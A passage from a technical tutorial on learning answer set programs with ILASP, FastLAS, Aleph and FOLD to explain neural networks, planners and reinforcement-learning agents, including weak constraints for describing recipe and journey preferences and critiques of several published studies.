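#pos(a@2, {yes}, {}, {x1.}).
#pos(b@2, {}, {yes}, {x1. x2.}).
```

The language bias allows `yes` as the head of a rule and the three features in the body, with or without `not`. One candidate is the empty program, which never derives `yes` and so has three errors. Another is a single rule of length 3, which is wrong only on 011:

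```
yes :- x1, not x2.
```

Adding a second rule removes the last error and brings the length to 7:

```
yes :- not x1, x2, x3.
```

| Program | Length | Errors | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 2 | Score, penalty 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 3 | **3** | 6 | 15 |
| One rule | 3 | 1 | 4 | **5** | 8 |
| Two rules | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | **7** |

With a penalty of p, the empty program scores 3p, the single rule 3 + p, and the pair 7. The empty program has the lowest score when p is below 1.5, the single rule when p is between 1.5 and 4, and the pair when p is above 4. No other program in this language scores lower than the best of these three at any penalty.

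The result also depends on the sample size. If each of the eight inputs occurs 100 times, the error counts are multiplied by 100 while the program lengths stay the same. With a penalty of 1, the scores become 300, 103 and 7, so the pair now has the lowest score instead of the empty program. Doubling the number of queries without changing the penalty may therefore produce a longer program, even though the network has not changed.

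Penalties also deal with contradictory labels. In a minimal case from D'Asaro, two examples share a context. One requires the atom `p` and must be covered, while the other forbids `p` and can be left uncovered for a penalty of 1. FastLAS returns the one-line program `p.` with a score of 2, one point for the rule and one for the uncovered example.

The definition of coverage has a loophole, because a single fitting answer set is enough. Suppose the language bias also allows an atom `no`, in heads and bodies alike. Then the learner can return the coin program from earlier in a new guise:

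```
yes :- not no.
no  :- not yes.
```

For every input, this program has one answer set with `yes` and one without, so it covers all eight examples. Its length is only 4, so it beats the other programs at penalties 2 and 5 even though it contains no information about the network. Allowing only features in rule bodies prevents this, because a program then has exactly one answer set for each input.

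### How hard the search is

Scoring one program is quick, but there are many possible programs. In the example, each of the three features can appear in a rule's body without negation, under `not`, or not at all, which gives 3^3 = 27 possible rules. A program can be any subset of these rules, so even three binary inputs give 2^27, or about 134 million, programs.

Law, Russo and Broda (2015) proved in *Learning Weak Constraints in Answer Set Programming* that, in the worst case, deciding whether a learning task has any solution is complete for NP with an NP oracle. The result applies to tasks without noise or variables, in which the program has to cover every example. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, even if finding one may take very long. An NP oracle is an imaginary device that answers any question in NP in one step. "Complete" means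 that the learning task is among the hardest problems that guessing and checking could solve with the help of such a device.

The oracle is needed because of negative examples. Checking a program against a negative example means showing that no answer set fits the description, and whether a fitting answer set exists is an NP question. A task built from a network's labels can avoid negative examples, as the three-bit task does by putting `yes` among the exclusions. A proposed solution can then include one fitting answer set for each example, and these can be checked quickly without an oracle. With finite penalties a solution always exists, because even the empty program counts as one, but finding the best program is still hard.

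### Four learners on the same example

*Aleph*, a widely used system by Ashwin Srinivasan, cuts down the search by starting from a single positive example. For input 100 it builds the *most specific clause*, the longest rule in the language that applies to it:

```
yes :- x1, not x2, not x3.
```

Every rule that applies to 100 uses some subset of these three conditions, so Aleph has eight rules to consider rather than 27. It starts with an empty body, adds conditions, and by default scores each rule by the number of positive examples it covers minus the number of negative ones. The rule `yes :- x1, not x2` gets the highest score, 2. Aleph keeps it, sets aside the two examples it covers, 100 and 101, and starts again from 011. Only the full three-condition rule covers 011 while avoiding every negative example, so Aleph ends with these two rules. For a picture of a teapot, the most specific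 clause would list every part and how it relates to the others, up to a depth the user sets.

Law and colleagues call this way of working through the examples a cover loop. They point out that it fails when learned rules can depend on each other through `not`, because a new rule may then leave an earlier example uncovered. Many cover-loop systems also do not guarantee that the final program is the best one.

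*ILASP* gives that guarantee. It first writes out all 27 rules and then alternates between two searches. One finds the program with the best estimated score, and the other looks for an example that shows the estimate to be too low. At penalty 2 the loop might begin like this:

1. The empty program has an estimated score of 0, but it does not cover 100. ILASP turns this conflict into a condition: a program covers 100 only if it contains at least one of the eight rules that apply there.
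2. The estimate for the empty program rises to 2, so the program `yes.`, which outputs yes for every input, now leads with 1. It is wrong on 000. The new condition is that a program must contain none of the eight rules that apply to 000.
3. The estimate for `yes.` rises to 3, and another program takes the lead.

The loop ends when the leading program's estimate equals its true score. Estimates can be too low but never too high, so no other program can be better. ILASP also checks which other examples depend on each new condition, so it often doesn't have to examine those examples one by one.

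Learning from conflicts saves a lot of time. The first version of ILASP took 486.2 seconds to learn the rules of a 4×4 sudoku because it first had to find and exclude 332,437 wrong programs. The second version worked out why a program was wrong and excluded all others that failed for the same reason. It learned the rules in 0.69 seconds, using nine such reasons. Every version still begins by listing all the possible rules, which Law and colleagues describe as the remaining bottleneck.

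*FastLAS* derives a small set of candidate rules from each example instead of using the full list. It chooses them so that at least one optimal program can still be built from the candidates. In the three-bit task, for instance, nine of the 27 rules apply to no input on which the network outputs yes, so they can only add to the score. In D'Asaro's illustration, a language bias with one head predicate and two body predicates gives ILASP ten candidate rules, while FastLAS, with a single example, keeps one.

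FastLAS users can also define the penalty for each rule. This is useful if some predicates are harder to read than others, but it gives users another way to distort an explanation. A bank could put a high penalty on any rule that mentions age, and the learner would then select programs that omit age even if they are slightly less faithful.

*FOLD*, which Farhad Shakerin, Elmer Salazar and Gopal Gupta published in 2017, learns defaults and exceptions. It adds plain conditions to a rule for as long as they make the covered examples purer. On the three-bit task, x1 and x3 are equally good first conditions. Say FOLD takes x1, which is right for 100 and 101 and wrong for 110 and 111. No further plain condition helps, so FOLD swaps the roles of the positive and negative examples and learns a rule for the exceptions. It then does the same for 011:

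```
yes :- x1, not ab1.
ab1 :- x2.
yes :- x2, x3, not ab2.
ab2 :- x1.
```

FOLD created the predicates `ab1` and `ab2` (for "abnormal"). The program gives the same outputs as the pair but has 11 atoms instead of 7. Some people may still find it easier to follow, since "yes if x1, unless x2" is close to how they would state a rule with an exception.

| Learner | What it can return | Finds the best-scoring program? |
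|---|---|---|
| Aleph | Prolog rules, including relations between parts | No |
| ILASP | Rules with `not`, recursion, choices between alternatives, constraints and weak constraints | Yes |
| FastLAS | Rules with `not`, but no recursion, choices or constraints of either kind | Yes, by a score the user defines |
| FOLD | Default rules whose exceptions may have exceptions of their own | No |

FastLAS or FOLD is enough to learn the rules in the loan case. The definition of a round trip through a graph needs ILASP because it is recursive. ILASP also learns weak constraints from ordering examples.

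### Rules from a planner's decisions

An agent's policy is also a classifier, with states as its inputs and actions as its classes. Researchers at the University of Verona first used ILASP in this way on planners, programs that choose each action by simulating many possible futures. In *From POMDP executions to policy specifications*, Meli, Mazzi and colleagues proposed learning rules from records of a planner's runs. *Learning Logic Specifications for Soft Policy Guidance in POMCP* (2023) put such rules back into the planner as advice. *Learning Logic Specifications for Policy Guidance in POMDPs* (Meli, Castellini and Farinelli, 2024) gives the fullest account. These planners are not neural networks, but ILASP learns from state-action pairs in both cases.

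In one of the two tasks, a robot crosses a 12×12 grid with four rocks. It gains 10 points for a valuable rock and loses 10 for a worthless one. The robot can check a rock from afar, with an accuracy that depends on the distance, so the planner keeps a running probability that each rock is valuable. The encoding uses facts such as `guess(1,80)`, meaning that rock 1 has an 80 per cent probability of being valuable, and `delta_x(1,3)`, meaning that it is three columns to the east.

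Meli and colleagues recorded 1,000 runs and kept the 492 with above-average rewards, which gave 8,487 examples for each action. From about 29,500 candidate rules, ILASP learned a program in about six minutes on a desktop processor. Among its rules are these:

```
east :- target(R), delta_x(R,D), D >= 1.
check(R) :- target(R), not sampled(R), guess(R,V), V <= 50.
exit :- guess(R,V), V <= 40, not sampled(R),
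        num_sampled(N), N >= 25.
```

The robot goes east if its target is to the east, and it checks a target whose chance of being valuable is 50% or less. Under the third rule, it leaves the grid once it has sampled a quarter of the rocks and some remaining rock looks bad, even if another remaining rock looks excellent. Meli and colleagues describe the third rule's last condition as a quarter of the rocks being *un*sampled, which contradicts their definition of the predicate, so even a rule this short is easy to misread.

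Two choices by Meli and colleagues affect what the rules describe. They discarded the below-average runs, so the rules describe the planner when things go well. They also set `target(R)` by marking the rock that the robot eventually sampled as the target of all the moves leading up to that point, instead of taking it from the planner's state. The rule for `east` therefore explains a move by something that happened later, although the program also has rules that pick a target from the current facts.

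The program covered between 57 per cent of the examples for `east` and 85 per cent for `check`. One sentence in the article calls these the shares *not* covered, but the article defines and uses the measure as the share covered. Some disagreement is inevitable because the planner samples at random. *Learning Symbolic Persistent Macro-Actions for POMDP Solving Over Time* (2025), a follow-up that also uses ILASP, calls the number of uncovered examples crucial for data from such random processes.

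In the second task, a version of the arcade game Pac-Man, ILASP took about 48 seconds to learn a single rule from 43,055 examples:

```
move(C) :- not wall(C), ghost(C,D,V), V <= 50, D <= 6.
```

The agent moves in direction C if there is no wall and the probability of a ghost within six steps is at most 50 per cent. The rule's reported coverage is 98 per cent, but in an open area with no ghosts nearby, it permits all four directions. The figure is therefore probably a better measure of how rarely the planner breaks the rule than of how often someone could use the rule to predict the planner's next move.

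In the rocks task, the planner needed 1,024 simulations per move with advice from the rules to do as well as it did with 32,768 without it, which cut the time per move from about 1 second to 0.1. The rules made no significant difference in the Pac-Man task. The gain in the rocks task shows that the rules are useful for that task, but it is weaker evidence that they describe the planner, because good advice can differ from what the planner did without it.

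### Rules from trained agents

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) apply the method to agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). They use three simulated environments.

In *Intersection*, a car crosses a junction among up to 14 other vehicles and can slow down, speed up or hold its speed. In *RWARE*, two robots share a warehouse of 11 by 10 cells with 32 shelves, two of which are wanted at any time. Each robot sees the cells up to three steps away and can go forward, turn left or right, or load and unload a shelf. The robots earn a point only when they deliver a wanted shelf. In *Simple Adversary*, two agents guard one of two landmarks against a third agent that does not know which landmark is the right one. The agents in the last two environments learned with MAPPO, which trains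 a neural network policy for several agents together. Veronese and colleagues describe the driver in *Intersection* as a neural network in the text but as a "simple tabular" agent in their captions, which would mean that it looks up its actions in a table.

For each environment they wrote a set of predicates by hand. In RWARE, `ego(n)`, `ego(g)` and `ego(b)` mean that the robot carries nothing, a wanted shelf or an unwanted one. The other three predicates give the direction and distance of wanted shelves, delivery points and the other robot. Every step then becomes one example, with the action taken as its inclusion, the other actions as its exclusions and the facts as its context. A robot that picks up a shelf might produce:

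```
#pos({load}, {forward, left, right},
     {ego(n). good_shelf(east,0). good_shelf(south,0).}).
```

Rule bodies contain only these facts and comparisons with constants. For one robot at the end of training ILASP learned ten rules, including:

```
forward :- ego(n), good_shelf(north,V), V <= 1.
forward :- ego(g), agent(east,V), V >= 0.
right   :- ego(g), goal(east,V), V >= 1.
load    :- ego(n), good_shelf(east,V), V <= 0,
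           good_shelf(south,W), W <= 0.
```

A robot that is carrying nothing goes forward if there is a wanted shelf just to the north. A robot that is carrying a wanted shelf turns right if there is a delivery point to the east. The last rule probably means that the robot loads a wanted shelf when the shelf is in its own cell, at distance zero in both directions, although Veronese and colleagues describe the shelf as one cell away. The comparison V >= 0 in the second rule is true of every distance. Meli and colleagues discarded rules that mention a number without comparing it with anything, and a similar restriction would explain why the comparison is there.

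None of the predicates records which way the robot faces. This isn't a problem if "north" means straight ahead. But if it means north on the map, the predicates don't determine whether going forward brings the robot closer to the shelf, so the rules can't reach high fidelity.

Veronese and colleagues measure fidelity by an *activation rate*. For an action a,

activation rate = (steps where the agent took a and the program derives a) / (steps where the agent took a)

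In RWARE the rate for the whole program rose from about 8 per cent early in training to almost 30 per cent at the end. If this is an average over steps, the program accounts for fewer than a third of the robots' actions. Picking one of the four actions at random would then match 25 per cent. Veronese and colleagues write that the rate for a whole program is the sum of the rates for its actions. If so, the average is less than 8 per cent per action. They define the task as finding a program that covers every example, so either ILASP left most of the examples uncovered or the rules did not generalize to new steps.

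The measure also ignores steps where the program derives an action that the agent did not take. A program with just the four facts `forward.`, `left.`, `right.` and `load.` would have a perfect rate for every action. The exclusions count against such a program when ILASP is learning, but the reported rates don't show how often the learned rules derive the wrong action. Also reporting how often the agent took an action when the program derived it would fix this.

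The rates for single actions are more informative than the total. In RWARE, the rate for `load` rose markedly during training, while the rates for the three movements hardly changed. Veronese and colleagues explain that a robot can replace one movement with others, such as a right turn with three left turns, but cannot replace loading. In Intersection, the rates are high for slowing down and speeding up and lower for holding speed. They explain that holding a low speed is different from holding a high speed. The encoding makes this problem worse than necessary because it has no predicate for the car's velocity, which is part of the agent's input.

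In Simple Adversary, the attacker's rates for moving up and down fell to zero partway through training. The landmarks are often almost level with each other, so the attacker had come to move mostly sideways, and its runs contained few vertical moves. The inputs here come from the agent's own behaviour, so the learner can infer little about situations the agent avoids.

Veronese and colleagues also compare programs with each other. Their *syntactic distance* is the share of all rule bodies in two programs that appear in only one of them. Their *semantic distance* compares the actions that the two programs derive from the same facts. During training, the programs for the two warehouse robots came to derive more similar actions, except for right turns, while their rules stayed about as different. This is plausible for two robots with the same job, since different rules can describe much the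 same behaviour. The programs for the two guards in Simple Adversary ended up almost as far apart semantically as those for a guard and the attacker, perhaps because each guard covers its own landmark. But programs that fit their agents loosely can also differ by accident. Ruling this out would require learning two programs from separate runs of the same agent and measuring the distance between them.

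The article gives no learning times. Each program requires a separate ILASP run, and Veronese and colleagues learned programs at many points in training, for every agent and in each of five or ten training repetitions. If each program took the six minutes that Meli and colleagues needed for the rocks, 100 programs would take ten hours.

Finally, they tested the rules from the small warehouse on records from larger and harder ones, up to 20 by 10 cells with 80 shelves. The activation rates generally fell, most of all in the larger warehouses, but the rate for `load` stayed fairly high. Veronese and colleagues suggest reusing the `load` rules to help train robots in such settings. One would first want to know how often these rules also activate when there is nothing to pick up.

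## Weak constraints as descriptions of preferences

The programs so far assign a class or an action to each input. Many networks instead rank things, such as search results, films or recipes. A ranking network can still be a classifier if its input is a pair of items and its classes are "first preferred", "second preferred" and "undecided". Fossemò and colleagues train such networks on people's tastes in Italian recipes. A short way to describe a ranking is to give each item a penalty and put the item with the lowest penalty first. Answer set programming does this with weak constraints.

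### Body, weight, level and terms

Calimeri, Faber and colleagues (2019) set out the standard notation for ASP in *ASP-Core-2 Input Language Format*. A weak constraint looks like this:

```
:~ b1, ..., bn. [w@l, t1, ..., tm]
```

The *body*, from b1 to bn, is a list of conditions, as in a rule. If the body holds in an answer set, that answer set incurs the *weight* w as a penalty at priority *level* l. A negative weight is a reward. The level defaults to 0. The *terms* t1 to tm determine which penalties count separately.

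Suppose someone likes meat and, less importantly, dislikes stewed food:

```
:~ value(meat, V).    [-V@2, V]
:~ value(stewing, V). [V@1, V]
```

Each recipe has its own answer set, given by facts about how large a part each ingredient and cooking method plays in it. A beef stew has a value of 3 for meat and 2 for stewing, so its penalty is −3 at level 2 and 2 at level 1. A ham omelette has a value of 1 for meat and 0 for stewing, so its penalty is −1 at level 2 and 0 at level 1.

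To compare two answer sets, we never add up costs from different levels. If cost(A, l) is the sum of the weights that A incurs at level l, then A beats B if there is a level l with

cost(A, l) < cost(B, l)  and  cost(A, k) = cost(B, k) for every k > l

We compare A and B on the highest-numbered level where their costs differ, and the one with the lower cost wins. If their costs are the same on every level, they tie. Here the stew wins because −3 is less than −1, and the costs on level 1 don't matter. If we swap the levels, the omelette wins because of the stewing constraint. If we put both constraints on one level, their costs add up and the dishes tie.

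| Arrangement | Beef stew | Ham omelette | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat at level 2, stewing at level 1 | −3, then 2 | −1, then 0 | Stew |
| Stewing at level 2, meat at level 1 | 2, then −3 | 0, then −1 | Omelette |
| Both at level 1 | −3 + 2 = −1 | −1 + 0 = −1 | Tie |

One sentence in Fossemò and colleagues' article gives the levels in the opposite order, starting with level 1. The paragraph ends with the correct rule, and the example in between can't reveal the slip, because the same answer set comes out best either way. But the order matters a great deal for reading the programs they learn, of which they give this as a typical case:

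```
:~ value(vegetables, V).           [-V@1, V]
:~ value(meat, V).                 [-V@2, V]
:~ value(difficulty, V).           [-V@3, V]
:~ value(stewing, V).              [V@4, V]
:~ value(dairies, V), category(3). [V@5, V]
```

Category 3 is first courses, so the program first compares the two recipes' dairy content, counting dairy only in first courses. Vegetables matter only if the recipes tie on the other four levels. A reader who started from level 1 would mistake vegetables for the most important feature.

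### Identical costs count once

For each answer set, the solver collects the weight, level and terms of every weak constraint whose body holds, after replacing the variables with values. It keeps these tuples in a set, so two with the same weight, level and terms count as one.

Law and colleagues illustrate this with a timetable that has two interview slots on Monday and two on Tuesday, any of which may be filled or empty. Here are three alternative constraints on it:

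```
:~ assign(D, S). [1@1]
:~ assign(D, S). [1@1, D]
:~ assign(D, S). [1@1, D, S]
```

The first weak constraint has no terms, so every filled slot produces the same tuple and the timetable gets a penalty of 1 no matter how many interviews it contains. The second produces one tuple for each day with interviews, so it counts those days. The third counts the interviews.

Two different constraints can also produce the same tuple. Suppose a program rewards vegetables and meat at level 1, each with the tail `[-V@1, V]`. A recipe with a value of 3 for both produces the tuple (−3@1, 3) twice, and its cost is −3. A recipe with 3 for vegetables and 2 for meat produces two different tuples and costs −5. The recipe with less meat is preferred, although both constraints reward larger amounts. Adding the feature's name as a term, as in `[-V@1, V, meat]`, prevents this by making the tuples distinct.

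The five-line recipe program avoids such collisions because each constraint has its own level. *Conflict-driven Inductive Logic Programming* (2021) considers only programs whose weak constraints are "independent", presumably to exclude collisions. Anyone who runs a learned program in an ASP solver should check for them, since they may make the program rank items differently from what a reader would expect.

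### Teaching an order

Weak constraints can't be learned from positive and negative examples alone. These examples specify what should or should not be an answer set, and a weak constraint never changes which sets are answer sets. If a program with a weak constraint covers all the examples, deleting the constraint leaves a shorter program that still covers them. A learner that looks for the shortest program will therefore never return a weak constraint.

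Earlier ILP systems had learned ratings such as "good" and "poor", but these don't reveal which of several good items is best. In 2015 Law and colleagues introduced *ordering examples*, and they call the resulting task *learning from ordered answer sets*. An ordering example consists of two descriptions, in the same form as positive examples, and a statement of how they compare. It comes in two strengths:

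- A *brave* ordering requires that at least one answer set fitting the first description beats at least one fitting the second.
- A *cautious* ordering requires that every answer set fitting the first description beats every one fitting the second.

In the timetable, let the first description be "both Monday slots filled, Tuesday empty" and the second "the first slot on each day filled". One timetable fits the first description and four fit the second, which leaves two slots open. If the program counts days, the Monday timetable has a penalty of 1 and the other four have a penalty of 2, so the program respects the ordering both bravely and cautiously. If it counts interviews, the Monday timetable has a penalty of 2 and the others have penalties of 2, 3, 3 and 4. The Monday timetable's penalty is then lower than three of the others but equal to the fourth, so the program respects the ordering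 only bravely.

Law and colleagues tested the method on timetables with nine slots, which can be filled in 512 ways. They generated 100 sets of preferences, each with one to three weak constraints drawn from 184 possibilities, and gave ILASP random orderings that agreed with these preferences. With about ten orderings, the learned program predicted 90 per cent of pairwise comparisons correctly. Descriptions helped only if they fixed more than half of the slots, and helped most at about 90 per cent. A cautious ordering of vaguer descriptions is more informative because it covers more pairs of timetables, but fewer such orderings are true.

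These results are encouraging about how many examples are needed, but the task was easier than describing a network because the correct answer was always a short program that the language bias allowed. A network's ranking may have no such description.

### From a network's output to a score

For recipes, the distinction between brave and cautious disappears. In *Iterative Learning of Answer Set Programs from Context Dependent Examples*, Law, Russo and Broda (2016) put each item's features into the context of its own example. With no other rules, each item then has exactly one answer set, so whatever holds in at least one answer set holds in every one.

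Fossemò and colleagues encode their networks' outputs in this way. Add a roast to the two dishes above, with 3 for meat and 0 for stewing. Suppose the network outputs "first preferred" for the pair (stew, omelette) and again for (roast, stew). The learner receives:

```
#pos(stew,     {}, {}, {value(meat,3). value(stewing,2).}).
#pos(omelette, {}, {}, {value(meat,1). value(stewing,0).}).
#pos(roast,    {}, {}, {value(meat,3). value(stewing,0).}).
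#brave_ordering(o1@2, stew, omelette, <).
#brave_ordering(o2@2, roast, stew, <).
```

The three positive examples require nothing and only introduce the dishes. The sign `<` means that the first dish must have a lower cost than the second. The sign would be `>` for "second preferred" and `=` for "undecided". The number after `@` is the penalty for missing the ordering. *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2018) defines the score as before, as program length plus the penalties of all uncovered examples. The length of a weak constraint is the number of conditions in its body.

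| Program | Length | Stew beats omelette? | Roast beats stew? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | No, tie | No, tie | 4 |
| Reward meat | 1 | Yes | No, tie | 3 |
| Penalise stewing | 1 | No | Yes | 3 |
| Reward meat at level 2, penalise stewing at level 1 | 2 | Yes | Yes | **2** |
| Penalise stewing at level 2, reward meat at level 1 | 2 | No | Yes | 4 |

ILASP would return the fourth program. Fossemò and colleagues set every penalty to 1 when they approximate a whole network. The first four programs in the table then all score 2, so ILASP could return the empty one instead. In general, at this penalty, a constraint with a single condition lowers the score only if it gains at least two pairs.

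Penalties can differ between examples. An infinite penalty forces the learner to cover an example. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), which also uses ILASP, describes finite penalties as a way to leave low-confidence examples uncovered in exchange for a simpler program. If a network outputs a probability for each class, those probabilities could serve as the confidences, so a pair classified with probability 0.95 would have a higher penalty than one classified with probability 0.4.

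"Undecided" is the most awkward of the three outputs. In Fossemò and colleagues' data it marks pairs where the person's preference is uncertain, often because their rankings were inconsistent. The sign `=` has a stronger meaning, that the two recipes have exactly the same cost on every level. A program with several numerical features rarely produces exact ties. The empty program produces only ties, so it scores better the more often a network is undecided.

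Leaving out the ties doesn't work well either. In their 2016 tests on simulated journeys, Law and colleagues first gave ILASP only strict preferences. Accuracy levelled off at around 85 per cent, and the learned programs often failed to predict when two journeys were equally good. When half of the examples were ties, accuracy rose to around 93 per cent. Those ties were real, since the hidden preferences ranked both journeys equally, but a network's "undecided" may only reflect too little training data.

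### What costs can express

Weak constraints can combine three kinds of preference. Costs on the same level add up, so a dish's advantage in one respect can offset a disadvantage in another. Higher levels take strict priority, so no advantage on a lower level can compensate for a disadvantage on a higher one. The body of a constraint can also restrict a cost to certain cases, so that dairy, for example, affects the cost only in first courses.

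They can also count over the parts of an item. ILASP's *Ordering Examples*, a page of the system's documentation, describes a traveller choosing between journeys made up of several legs. With shorter names for the predicates, the program that ILASP learns from the traveller's choices is:

```
:~ walk(Leg), crime(Leg, C), C > 3. [1@3, Leg]
:~ bus(Leg).                        [1@2, Leg]
:~ walk(Leg), metres(Leg, D).       [D@1, Leg]
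```

The traveller's first priority is to avoid walking through areas with a crime rating above 3. After that, the traveller prefers to take fewer buses and walk a shorter distance. The traveller prefers a journey with a 500-metre walk through an area rated 2 to one with a 1,000-metre walk through an area rated 5, because their penalties at priority level 3 are 0 and 1. Two journeys that each consist of two bus legs are equally good, even if one passes through an area rated 5, because the traveller is on the bus there. The program works for journeys with any number of legs.

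Priorities can depend on circumstances too. ILASP's *User Preference Learning* describes adding the weather to each example, so that the learner can make walking distance the top priority when it rains. One more line would do this:

```
:~ raining, walk(Leg), metres(Leg, D). [D@4, Leg]
```

In dry weather every journey costs 0 at level 4, and level 3 decides as before.

Other preferences are harder to state briefly. Someone may like a moderate amount of chilli best, but with V and −V as the only weights, the cost of a feature can only rise or only fall with its amount. Describing a peak in the middle takes extra comparisons, or a predicate in the background knowledge for the distance from the ideal amount. Exchange rates between features are a similar problem. On a single level, these weights make one unit of meat offset exactly one unit of stewing. The ASP standard allows arithmetic in weights,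 so the formula of the loan network, balance plus 200 times credit score, fits into two lines:

```
:~ bank_balance(X, B). [-B@1, balance, X]
:~ credit_score(X, S). [-200*S@1, score, X]
```

With each applicant in a separate context, these lines rank applicants exactly as the network's total does. But ILASP could learn them only if someone had included the weight −200*S in the language bias. For a network with many hidden units, an exact program would be long even if the language bias allowed a lot of arithmetic.

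### Cycles and near-ties

Any program of weak constraints produces a consistent ranking. If the stew beats the omelette and the omelette beats the salad, the stew also beats the salad, because all three comparisons use the same costs. A network that compares pairs need not be consistent. The networks of Fossemò and colleagues receive the features of both recipes as a single list of 34 numbers and output one of the three classes. Nothing in this design prevents a cycle in which the salad also beats the stew. Which recipe wins can even depend on which comes first in the list.

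Weak constraints cannot represent cyclic preferences. Law and colleagues proved in 2015 that a task has no solution covering every example if its cautious orderings form a cycle. This also holds for brave orderings when each recipe has one answer set. With finite penalties, the learner still returns a program, but the program misses at least one pair in every cycle.

This puts a ceiling on fidelity that we can estimate before running ILASP. Take random groups of three recipes with no recipe in common, and have the network compare the three pairs in each group. If one group in ten forms a cycle, no program can agree with the network on more than 29 of every 30 pairs. A network that picked the winner of each pair by coin toss would form a cycle in a quarter of the groups. (A network that computes one score per recipe and then compares the scores never forms a cycle.)

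Ties cause a related problem. A network may output a tie between recipes with 1 and 2 units of chilli, and between 2 and 3, yet clearly favour 1 over 3. This is natural if small differences are hard to notice. But if a program's costs tie in the first two comparisons, they also tie in the third, so again no program can match all three outputs.

A reader can't tell from the learned program whether the network's preferences are inconsistent, because the program makes them look coherent either way. Smoothing out inconsistencies may be welcome when describing a person's preferences, but they may be what someone auditing a network most needs to know about.

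### Different numbers, same ranking

It is tempting to read the weights as measures of importance, but many different weights give the same ranking. Doubling every weight on a level changes nothing, and neither does renumbering levels 2 and 1 as 7 and 3. Even the difference between levels and weights can disappear. If the values for stewing are whole numbers from 0 to 9, these two lines rank dishes exactly as the program with meat at level 2 does:

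```
:~ value(meat, V).    [-10*V@1, V, meat]
:~ value(stewing, V). [V@1, V, stewing]
```

One more unit of meat is worth 10, and no difference in stewing can exceed 9. The two programs therefore always rank dishes the same way, even though one seems to describe strict priority and the other an exchange rate of ten to one.

In *The Complexity and Generality of Learning Answer Set Programs*, Law, Russo and Broda (2018) say that a learning framework can distinguish two programs if some learning task has the first as a solution but not the second. No number of ordering examples can distinguish programs that rank all possible items in the same way. Conditions can also be interchangeable. In Law and colleagues' timetable example, every interview is for course c1 or course c2, so ILASP can penalise either "the course is c1" or "the course is not c2", which have the same length and the same effect.

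Programs can also tie for the best score while ranking items differently. Fossemò and colleagues give an example with three items, whose values for a feature p are 1, 2 and 3. Only the second item belongs to category 1. Two orderings with penalty 2 put the first and second items ahead of the third, and one with penalty 1 puts the second ahead of the first. A program that prefers lower values of p has length 1 and misses only the last ordering, so it scores 2. Another program puts category 1 first and then prefers lower values. It has length 2, misses nothing and also scores 2. (Fossemò and colleagues describe the learned program as preferring *higher* values, which would miss both of the heavier orderings and score 5. They probably reversed the sign.)

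The numbers in the square brackets have meaning only through the comparisons the program implies, such as "any increase in meat outweighs any change in stewing". Readers should therefore rely on these comparisons and check them against the network.

### Hard rules and linear scores

ASP programmers call an ordinary constraint, written with `:-` instead of `:~`, a *hard constraint*. Writing "no meat" as a hard constraint excludes the stew, whereas writing it as a weak constraint only ranks the stew lower. Hard constraints are suitable for allergies and laws, but tastes are better written as weak constraints.

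Ordinary rules could describe the network's comparisons directly:

```
first :- value(1, meat, V), value(2, meat, W), V > W + 1.
```

A rule about pairs of recipes can, for example, output "first preferred" if the first recipe has at least two more units of meat than the second. Such rules can express both noticeable differences and cyclic preferences, so they can match some networks more closely than weak constraints can. But they may contradict each other, and they don't by themselves rank a hundred recipes. Using weak constraints assumes that the network's behaviour is close to a ranking, and that assumption needs testing.

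A *linear score* multiplies each feature by a number and adds up the results. Weak constraints on a single level compute such a score if each body contains one feature and its weight is a fixed multiple of the feature's value. Enough of one feature can then always make up for another. A program with several levels rules this out, which makes the program easier to apply by hand, because one can often stop after the first level.

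Strict priority also has the drawback that a program with meat on the top level ranks two recipes by meat however small the difference is. A network's internal numbers usually change gradually with its inputs, so when the amounts of meat are almost equal, a large difference in stewing may well determine the network's preference. Rounding the features to whole numbers, which ASP solvers require, reduces this problem by turning small differences into ties. The coarseness of the rounding therefore affects how often the lower levels matter, although it isn't recorded in the learned program.

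### Reading a network as a knowledge base

All these programs come from a network's outputs. In *An ASP approach for reasoning on neural networks*, Giordano and Theseider Dupré start from the weights instead and do no learning. They treat a trained network as a *weighted conditional knowledge base*, a collection of statements of the form "typical Cs are Ds", each with a number that gives its strength.

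Each unit in the network represents a concept, and its activation is the degree to which the current input belongs to that concept. If unit C receives a connection from unit D with weight w, the knowledge base contains "typical Cs are Ds" with strength w. A negative weight makes Ds less typical as Cs. Typicality is relative to a concept, so one person can be a more typical swimmer than another but a less typical student.

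A user then proposes a property to check. For a loan network it might be "typical accepted applicants have a high credit score, to a degree of at least 0.8". The ASP program generates answer sets that represent consistent activations of all the units, with each activation restricted to a finite set of values. It selects those in which the degree of "accepted" is highest and checks whether the credit score is high enough in all of them. Giordano and Theseider Dupré proved that the method gives correct answers for the logic they use. As a proof of concept, they tried it on small networks from a 1991 comparison of learning algorithms. With Mario Alviano, they later used weak constraints in new encodings that can handle larger search spaces.

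In the work of Fossemò and colleagues, the learner returns weak constraints as its description of preferences. In the later encodings by Alviano and colleagues, weak constraints instead help the solver find the most typical cases, and the user may never look at them. The knowledge base is as large as the network and no easier to read.

Induction can suggest a pattern that nobody had thought of, but the pattern may fail on pairs that the learner did not see. Checking a knowledge base can show that a property holds for every typical case, apart from the error due to restricting the activations, but someone has to think of the property first. The check also provides little information about atypical cases, such as applicants the network barely accepts.

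## Experiments with weak constraints on preference models

In three rounds of experiments, a group of researchers in Italy has tried to describe models of people's tastes with weak constraints. In *Towards an Inductive Logic Programming Approach for Explaining Black-Box Preference Learning Systems*, D'Asaro, Spezialetti and colleagues (2020) applied ILASP to support vector machines, classifiers that separate classes by the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them, and learned both global and local programs. Among other uses, they proposed finding unwanted biases in a model whose training data are not available.

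In *Using Inductive Logic Programming to globally approximate Neural Networks for preference learning* (2022), Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues moved on to neural networks but learned only global programs, and wrote that they "haven't obtained very good results". In 2026, Fossemò and colleagues repeated the global experiments, added local ones, and concluded that ILASP can make such a network transparent. Global fidelity was around 70 per cent in both studies, so any judgement of the method depends heavily on how that figure is interpreted.

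### Recipes, rankings and networks

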